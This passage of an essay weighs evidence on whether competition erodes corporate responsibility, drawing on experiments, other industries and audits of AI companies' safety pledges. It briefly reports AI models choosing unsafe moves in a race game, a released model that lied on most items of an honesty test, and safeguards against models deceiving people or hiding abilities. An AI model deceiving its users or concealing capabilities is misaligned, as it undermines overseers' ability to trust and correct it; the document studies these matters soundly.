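### Paying to avoid harm

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao created a laboratory market with firms, consumers and third parties. Firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently chose the more responsible product, and consumers paid a premium for it. This contradicts the claim that customers will never pay extra to protect strangers, which is one step in the argument that competition punishes responsible firms.

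Responsible behavior generally persisted when the market changed, including when competition among sellers increased. A second study found that responsible behavior was less common in Chinese markets than in Swiss ones. Different populations can therefore behave differently under the same market rules, so a result from Zurich may not predict how developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou will behave.

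The experiment's rules also specified which kind of production hurt someone and by how much, which an AI company's customers rarely know.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In a competitive market, if a company turns down a profitable deal for ethical reasons, a rival may take the deal instead. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments on what they called the replacement excuse, the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it anyway. They compared selfish choices when another participant could step in and when nobody could.

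*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), the working-paper version, reports that participants were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place, but only when no social norm clearly classified the selfish act as immoral. The published version is more cautious, describing the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect.

People can use the excuse even when it is false. In the two-firm example, refusing was pointless only if the rival would cause just as much extra harm, and people who want the profit have a reason to overestimate how likely that is. Unlike an experimenter, who can control whether a replacement exists, a developer has to guess what its rivals would do.

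A company that adopts a competitor clause makes a version of this excuse part of its policy. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause pledge, that rivals were pressing ahead, has the same form. If the experimental result applies to companies, the excuse should have the least influence where the industry already agrees that an act is wrong, such as helping a customer build a biological weapon. It should have more influence over how long to test a new model, because developers have no settled norm about that.

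### Forty-five answers to one question

These experiments used different definitions of competition and moral behavior. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much those definitions matter. They asked independent research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, with a competitive and a control condition. They ran 45 of the designs at once, randomly assigning 18,123 participants across them, about 400 per design. The teams registered their analyses in advance so that they could not leave out disappointing results.

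The designs varied widely:

- In one, participants solved puzzles and earned £0.10 for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competitive condition earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated.
- In another, the competitive condition offered £10 to the best of 25 people at a computer task. All participants then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.
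- A third gave competitors symbolic medals for their performance, then measured whether they would raise or lower other people's earnings at a small cost to themselves.

On average, competition made behavior slightly worse. With a common method of analysis, the effect was −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. If behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behavior, two gave at least suggestive evidence that it improved behavior, and the other 36 were inconclusive.

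Even this small average may overstate the effect. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the two conditions, which can make comparisons between them unreliable. The estimated effect across the other 41 designs was about −0.066. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly.

Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect of competition varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. This excludes the random error from having only about 400 participants per design. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

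A larger sample can't solve this problem, because a study that used a single design would measure the effect in that design very precisely but reveal little about competition in general. According to Huber and colleagues, even an enormous study of this kind could produce a result anywhere from −0.415 to 0.246. Falk and Szech's gap between 46% and 72% converts to roughly 0.6 on the same scale, about seven times the average, so a reader who knew only their mouse experiment would greatly overestimate the usual effect.

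No experiment has tested competition under the conditions of the AI industry. The average result across online games is a poor prediction for the industry unless researchers know which features make competition harmful. To identify those features, Huber and colleagues classified the experimental designs by the type of moral behaviour, whether winning paid money, and whether misconduct helped people win. Together these features explained at most 6.4% of the variation in results.

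The last of those features is central to the two-firm example, in which a company gains customers by dropping a safeguard. The data did not clearly show the expected result, that competition does more damage where misconduct helps people win. However, with only 45 designs, the study had limited power to detect such a difference. Its prizes were also too small to show what people would do for a large gain.

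### AI races between human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each player in a pair chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward.

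The player who had gone further won a £2 prize, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance held up. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, than in the other two. (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the test statistics are clear.)

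Even a 90% maximum may have had so little effect partly because a small lead was enough to win the whole prize, and a player could get that lead with a single Unsafe choice. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, they tie, and each earns 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them all, so the expected payoff is about 99 points.

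The main findings came from exploratory analysis. In one model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This could be retaliation or fear of losing, but it could also mean that some pairs were more reckless than others. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the estimated influence of the opponent's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

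The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play by those who were ahead.

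The experiment also can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant competed and there was no comparison group developing the same technology without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game measured caution rather than concern for others.

### AI races between AI agents

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had copies of seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic race against each other in the same game. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. These results are evidence about the models and can't be used to infer what executives would choose.

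Each model also played far more uniformly than people did. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. In races with three to five agents, the additional competitors had no consistent effect across models.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether an AI player understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers put the same rules into different stories, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. Qwen was not among the seven models compared with human players, so these results may not apply to them, but they show that plausible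 moves don't prove a model is reasoning strategically.

An earlier simulation, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), had AI agents play users, developers and regulators. It left competition between developers for future work.

### From participants to companies

The most obvious difference between these experiments and the AI industry is the stakes. A participant might gain £2 or 20 francs, while a frontier developer might gain or lose billions of dollars. Under Hart and Zingales's rule, larger stakes alone need not change the decision, because it depends on the ratio of the profit from causing harm to the damage, and multiplying both by a million leaves that ratio the same. But giving up 20 francs doesn't threaten a participant's livelihood, while a company that gives up enough revenue may lose its investors and its place at the frontier. None of the experiments put anyone in that position.

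Frontier developers also deal with the same few rivals for years, whereas most laboratory participants compete with strangers they will never meet again. The AI race game was an exception, since pairs stayed together throughout. Its players were more likely to choose Safe or Unsafe after their opponent had made the same choice. Repeated dealings could therefore help either to maintain a standard or to destroy it, although players in the game could see every move, while a developer can cut its testing in private.

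Participants decided alone or with one trading partner, while major decisions at a company pass through executives, lawyers and a board. If Falk and Szech were right that sharing a decision reduces guilt, a board could make harmful choices easier. But a board could also make them harder by requiring someone to defend them to colleagues. Experiments with individuals can't show which effect is stronger, or whether a PBC's balancing duty changes it. The work on the replacement excuse suggests that a specific norm would help more than a general one. Directors can't work out from a charter's general commitment to benefit humanity whether releasing a particular model next week is wrong.

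Companies also face much more public scrutiny than anonymous participants do. Bartling, Valero and colleagues studied public discussion in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (2024). In a press release from idw, a German science news service, Bartling said the findings showed that such discussion can promote responsible behavior. The study did not consider differences in nationality or income, which could make agreements harder to sustain. Frontier developers are based in rival countries, and some have far more money than others.

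## Evidence from other industries on competition and responsibility

Data on real companies come from decisions with high stakes, which laboratory experiments lack. But researchers cannot assign rivals to companies at random, and industries with many competitors may differ in other ways from industries with few. The better studies therefore use an outside event that suddenly increased competition, or compare companies that face rivals with similar companies that do not.

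### Studies in which competition raised responsibility

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied cuts in American import tariffs. These cuts make foreign goods cheaper, which exposes domestic manufacturers to more competition for reasons that have little to do with how responsible they are. Flammer identified 34 large cuts in the 1990s, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average. Flammer then matched 254 affected companies with 254 unaffected ones of similar size, profitability and past responsibility, and compared how their responsibility ratings changed over the following three years.

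The ratings came from KLD, a firm that advised socially minded investors and credited companies with "strengths" in areas such as employee relations and product quality. Companies had an average of 1.75 strengths before the tariff cuts. Afterward, the affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the unaffected ones, an increase of 18% to 23%. The result was similar for tariff cuts made under multilateral trade agreements, which are harder for a single industry to influence.

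The gains went mostly to people who do business with the company. Affected companies gained an extra 0.17 strengths relating to employees and 0.13 relating to customers, but only 0.06 relating to the environment. The effect on society at large was practically zero (0.001). The overall effect was more than twice as large among companies that sold to consumers as among those that sold to other businesses.

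Flammer argues that American manufacturers could not match foreign rivals on cost, so they relied on their closer relationships with local customers and workers. A similar case in AI would be an American developer that responds to low-priced Chinese models by promoting its privacy protections. The explanation applies less well to competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither has an obvious local advantage. The study also excludes companies that competition drove out of business within a year of the tariff cut, because each company needed a rating both before and after it.

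Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, also found better social responsibility ratings in more competitive industries, measuring competition by both market concentration and imports. Companies in these industries polluted less too. The main weakness is that concentration may not be the cause of these differences. As Flammer pointed out, managers who think long term may choose certain kinds of industry, and companies may improve their conduct to keep rivals out.

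Fernández-Kranz and Santaló found that responsibility also varied more between companies in competitive industries. This makes sense if some companies use responsibility to attract customers while others compete on price. But a higher average level of responsibility does little to protect the public if one careless company can cause a disaster, as a frontier developer might.

Changes in competition law provide broader evidence. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ding, Levine and colleagues, 2020) combined data on the laws of 48 countries with data on companies from 2002 to 2015. It found that companies increased their social responsibility activities when competition intensified, especially in countries whose social norms favored such conduct. But governments may change other policies at the same time as competition law, so the cause is harder to isolate than in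 a study of tariffs on particular products.

### Why ratings are a weak measure of harm

A company can earn a better responsibility rating without doing less harm. Flammer's index added up the "strengths" that KLD recorded and ignored the "concerns", because earlier research had found that the two are not opposite ends of one scale. That was a reasonable statistical decision, but a company's score could rise because of its employee benefits while its factories became more dangerous to their neighbors.

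Counting strengths also gives a minor benefit the same weight as a major one. The employee category covered flexible working, union relations, health and safety, and stock ownership. Public relations could also influence the analysts. Flammer found similar results after accounting for changes in advertising spending, but advertising spending would not capture every way a company can build a good reputation.

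Ratings are especially uninformative about rare disasters. If a company halves a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of catastrophe, its record will almost certainly look the same as before. A rating agency can give credit for policies and committees, but it cannot observe whether they prevented a disaster. These studies therefore show that competition can encourage activities that look responsible to a rating agency, but not that it reduces harm.

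### When customers want the misconduct

Vehicle emissions tests provide a more direct measure of conduct. In New York State, private garages test cars for excess pollution. A driver whose car fails may have to pay for repairs and may take future business to another garage. When a car passes improperly, other people breathe most of its pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles were more likely to pass a car, after accounting for its make, model, age and mileage.

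Each additional rival raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise fail. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition therefore seems to make a widespread problem somewhat worse, but is probably not its main cause.

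Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of fraud, since higher pass rates alone do not prove it. One way to cheat is to erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, which also resets some of its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so this method was harder to use on them. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Additional rivals also had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

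Another check was less conclusive. Some garages tested only vehicles from a single fleet, such as a city's police cars, and did not compete for customers, so their pass rates should not have depended on the number of garages nearby. But the regression implies that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional garage nearby. Competition cannot explain this, so areas with more garages must differ in other ways that could also distort the main estimate.

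New garages were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose more steeply with the number of rivals. Bennett and colleagues concluded from this steeper rise that new garages led the race to the bottom. According to the same regression, however, new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five nearby rivals, and the average in the data was 1.6.

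The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. Fixed prices are one of the conditions under which Dewatripont and Tirole expected competition to lower standards. The result may therefore apply less well to AI services whose prices developers can adjust.

Car manufacturers have cheated on emissions too, even though they can set their own prices. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study based on cars' actual emissions, because Volkswagen had installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. The researchers measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. Manufacturers cheated more where competition was fiercer. The study relied on statistical models of the car market rather than a sudden external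 change in competition, so it is weaker evidence of causation than Flammer's study of tariff cuts.

### Pollution can also fall under competition

Pollution mostly harms strangers, yet several studies have found that it falls when companies face more foreign competition. One reason is that waste costs money: Lehr (2025), in *Import competition and firm-level CO2 emissions*, argued that a manager struggling to keep a company alive will cut costs, which should reduce its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output. Feng and Wei (2026), in *Import competition and pollution abatement*, found that import competition reduced Chinese companies' sulfur dioxide emissions relative to output between 2000 and 2012. A company's total pollution can still rise while its emissions relative to output fall, if its output grows quickly enough.

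Companies can also move pollution elsewhere. *Trade Policy Uncertainty, Offshoring, and the Environment* (Choi, Hyun and colleagues, 2023) studies American factories after the United States gave China permanent normal trade status, which removed the threat of sudden tariff increases. The factories emitted less toxic pollution, particularly where their companies obtained goods from abroad, so some of the pollution may have moved to other countries.

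### A voluntary program without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a closer parallel to AI companies' voluntary commitments than tariffs or emissions tests are. American chemical manufacturers adopted it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident damaged the reputation of all of them.

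The industry's main trade association required every member to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments similarly let AI developers choose their own risk thresholds.

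King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that joined were dirtier to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster than non-members.

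In King and Lenox's simpler models, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for fixed differences between companies, but that stricter test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined late or left early. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The data therefore do not establish that the program made pollution worse.

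The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise large improvements even if the program had achieved nothing. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) similarly lists a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without figures for comparable non-members, readers cannot tell how much the program contributed.

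The program may have protected companies' reputations more than the public. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry created its self-regulatory program. This could reduce the industry's incentive to police itself. In the two-firm example, each firm earns 90 if both keep the safeguard and 70 if both drop it. If neither firm suffered from the backlash against the other, each would earn 85 when both dropped it, so each would lose only 5 instead of 20.

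Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the program reduced accidents at members' plants by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, between 1988 and 2001. To isolate the program's effect, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made companies more likely to join. They assumed this pressure did not directly affect accidents, which would be wrong if it made managers more careful in general. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

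In 2005 the association began requiring independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found that this had no significant effect on accidents, and suggested that plants already had their own reasons to prevent them. An explosion injures a company's workers and destroys its equipment, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbors. The paper also reports some evidence that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants in the program's early years, then made larger reductions after certification began. Outside checks may therefore matter most for promises that a company has little reason of its own to keep.

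Self-regulation in the nuclear power industry was more successful. King and Lenox noted that fewer companies took part, that regulation had reduced competition between them, and that a government regulator could punish those that fell short. All three differences favor self-regulation, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

### Visible and invisible responsibility

These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of competition depends on whether customers reward responsible conduct. Competition should encourage visible responsibility, meaning conduct that customers can observe and value enough to reward, because a company that neglects it loses sales. It should discourage invisible responsibility, meaning conduct that mainly benefits strangers or that customers cannot check, because a company that skips it saves money.

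Customers often cannot observe whether a company acts responsibly, even if they care about it. Someone buying a shirt cannot tell by looking at it or wearing it whether a child made it. Calveras and Ganuza (2010), in *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility*, pointed out that companies must communicate such qualities through imperfect channels, including certification, activists, the media and advertising. These channels can inform customers, but a company is then rewarded for what outsiders learn about its conduct, which may differ from what it does.

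The distinction fits Flammer's findings well, since competition improved ratings for customers and employees but not for society at large. It also fits the emissions tests, in which customers rewarded garages for conduct that harmed other people. Responsible Care is less direct evidence because researchers who studied it did not measure competition, though it too seems to have worked better where companies had a private reason to comply. The distinction is incomplete, because the studies of falling pollution show that competition can also reduce harm to strangers when doing so saves money. It is also an explanation after the fact, and none of these studies was designed to test it.

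### Sorting AI companies' commitments

The table applies the distinction to AI. The last column is an inference from other industries, not a finding about AI developers.

| Commitment | Main beneficiaries | What customers can observe | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Customers | Errors in everyday use | Strengthens it |
| Privacy | Customers | Known breaches and outside audits | Mostly strengthens it |
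| Protecting model weights from theft | The developer and the public | Very little | Supports it only as far as theft would hurt the developer |
| Refusing dangerous requests | The public | Refusals, including mistaken ones | Weakens it if refusals drive customers away |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | The public | Published reports, but not how thorough the tests were | Weakens it |
| Pausing development | The public | A late or missing product | Weakens it most |

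Competition is less likely to protect privacy than reliability because customers may never learn that a developer misused their data. Refusals could rank higher in the table. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website may want strict safeguards to protect its reputation, even if an individual user would prefer fewer.

Pauses are the hardest commitment for a market to reward, because everyone benefits from a pause, including a rival's customers, but only the pausing developer's customers have to put up with an older product. A pause also gives competitors time to catch up. Publicity could make a developer's restraint more visible, but customers would still have to value that restraint more than a better model.

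Employees could be an exception, because they can see how thoroughly a company tests its models and may care about people outside the company. Flammer's data offer only limited support for this, because the employee-related strengths covered how companies treated their own staff. A company can retain researchers with generous stock grants instead of careful testing.

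## Audits of AI companies against their own promises

Several groups have compared what AI companies promised with what they did. Some score many companies against a common list of criteria, while others look for individual breaches. Unlike laboratory experiments and data from other industries, these audits examine frontier developers and their actual promises. But auditors depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

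### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

The most systematic of these audits, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories. Fifteen of them signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The audit turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each with a quotation from the original text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the quotation described.

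Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, one commitment includes "protecting children" but doesn't explain what a company would have to do.

The average score was 53%.

| Company | Share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
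| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The paper's text lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator. Since the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, small differences in rank mean little.

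Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none earned full marks. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which does not fit the individual scores. A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because describing security measures in public can weaken them, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. Still, at least one company published enough to earn the point for each of the three security indicators.

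Companies scored second-lowest on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero. Missing evidence is a stronger sign here that a company hasn't kept the commitment, because a company that offers a reward has good reason to advertise it.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks named in the commitments or shared non-public information with the government. This resembles other industries, where companies do more of what customers can see and reward.

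The highest average, 92% for watermarking and related ways of identifying AI-generated content, is misleading because the commitment covers only audio and images, and half the companies made no models that produce either. A company with nothing to watermark could receive four points, as many as Apple earned on all eight commitments together. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

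Some companies had rated themselves more generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and gave no points for it under information sharing.

The evidence stops at December 31, 2024, so the scores don't cover any changes to safety frameworks since then. They also lack a baseline. The researchers searched for actions from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. They recommended that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they had done differently because of it.

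### Who published a safety framework

No one has repeated the White House scoring with later evidence, but other groups have checked the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, listed twelve companies that had published a framework. By then twenty companies had made the promise.

METR's list included ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They had specifically promised to publish one, so their failure to do so can be established without judging the quality of any framework.

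In July 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, assessed twelve AI companies and found weak or very weak practices at all of them, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent than the White House study. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute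 averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

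An A is worth 4.0 on this scale. The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts disagreed by more than these margins. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a justification for every score.

Much of the index has little to do with promises. It includes models' results on safety benchmarks, for instance, and lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. Where the experts did consider promises, their main complaint concerned pauses. They found that four companies had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to stop if their models approached a danger threshold:

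- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI added its competitor clause.
- Google DeepMind in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments, though the index gives no details of the change.

The same four companies had once banned military uses of their models, and all of them reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

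The experts also compared companies' whistleblowing policies with their conduct. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. A rating based only on published policies would not have reflected this.

Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it dropped its pause pledge. Safety frameworks are only one of the six domains, and the experts graded each framework as a whole, so a company can drop its most demanding promise without a visible change in its grade. Readers can learn more about whether companies keep their promises from the experts' comments than from the letter grades.

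The index also doesn't cover some relevant later events. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused training for two weeks and that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's framework. New security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

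### Comparing the index's editions

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its safety assessment of AI companies. The first, in 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, while the other five received D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In July 2025 OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, according to the title of the institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December 2025 edition, described a growing gap between the top three companies and the rest.

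Anthropic and Meta have better grades than in 2024, while four companies' grades fell between December 2025 and July 2026. Some of these changes may come from the method. The latest edition added two indicators, on military use and major safety incidents, either of which could lower a company's grade even if its behavior had not changed. The panel also had one new expert. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

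The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and it campaigns for binding rules. When it released the July 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. These views don't make the grades wrong, but a panel with other views might have graded more gently or had other priorities.

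The choice of indicators also reflects a position. The index gives companies credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that declines misses this credit even if it never promised to support a ban. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls.

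Better grading could not fix the gaps in the index's evidence. The institute acknowledged that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. For this reason, it left out spending on the security of model weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) added that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

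### The Midas Project's findings

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, uses its Watchtower website to track changes to companies' safety policies and look for releases that break them. Because the group searches for violations, its findings can't show how often companies keep their promises. But the findings are more specific than a grade, and a reader can check each one against the policy's text. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarizes the group's findings on four developers.

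In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The Future of Life Institute's experts independently criticized xAI for having no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions.

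The case against Google relies more on inference. Its framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for seven days without seeing an evaluation of it.

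Anthropic changed its rules rather than breaking them. Gallagher wrote that shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, the company published a separate document to comply with it, less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and Anthropic removed its pause commitment soon afterward. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its current rules would have found nothing wrong.

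### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's best-known allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect in January, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise.

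OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

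Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cited the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who agreed. On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

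Even if OpenAI's reading of the disputed rule is correct, the company explained the rule only when it released the model the rule applied to, and it decided for itself whether the model met the condition. No independent body could settle either point before the release, and California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. The allegation therefore remains unproven, but the episode shows how much a framework's effect depends on who interprets it.

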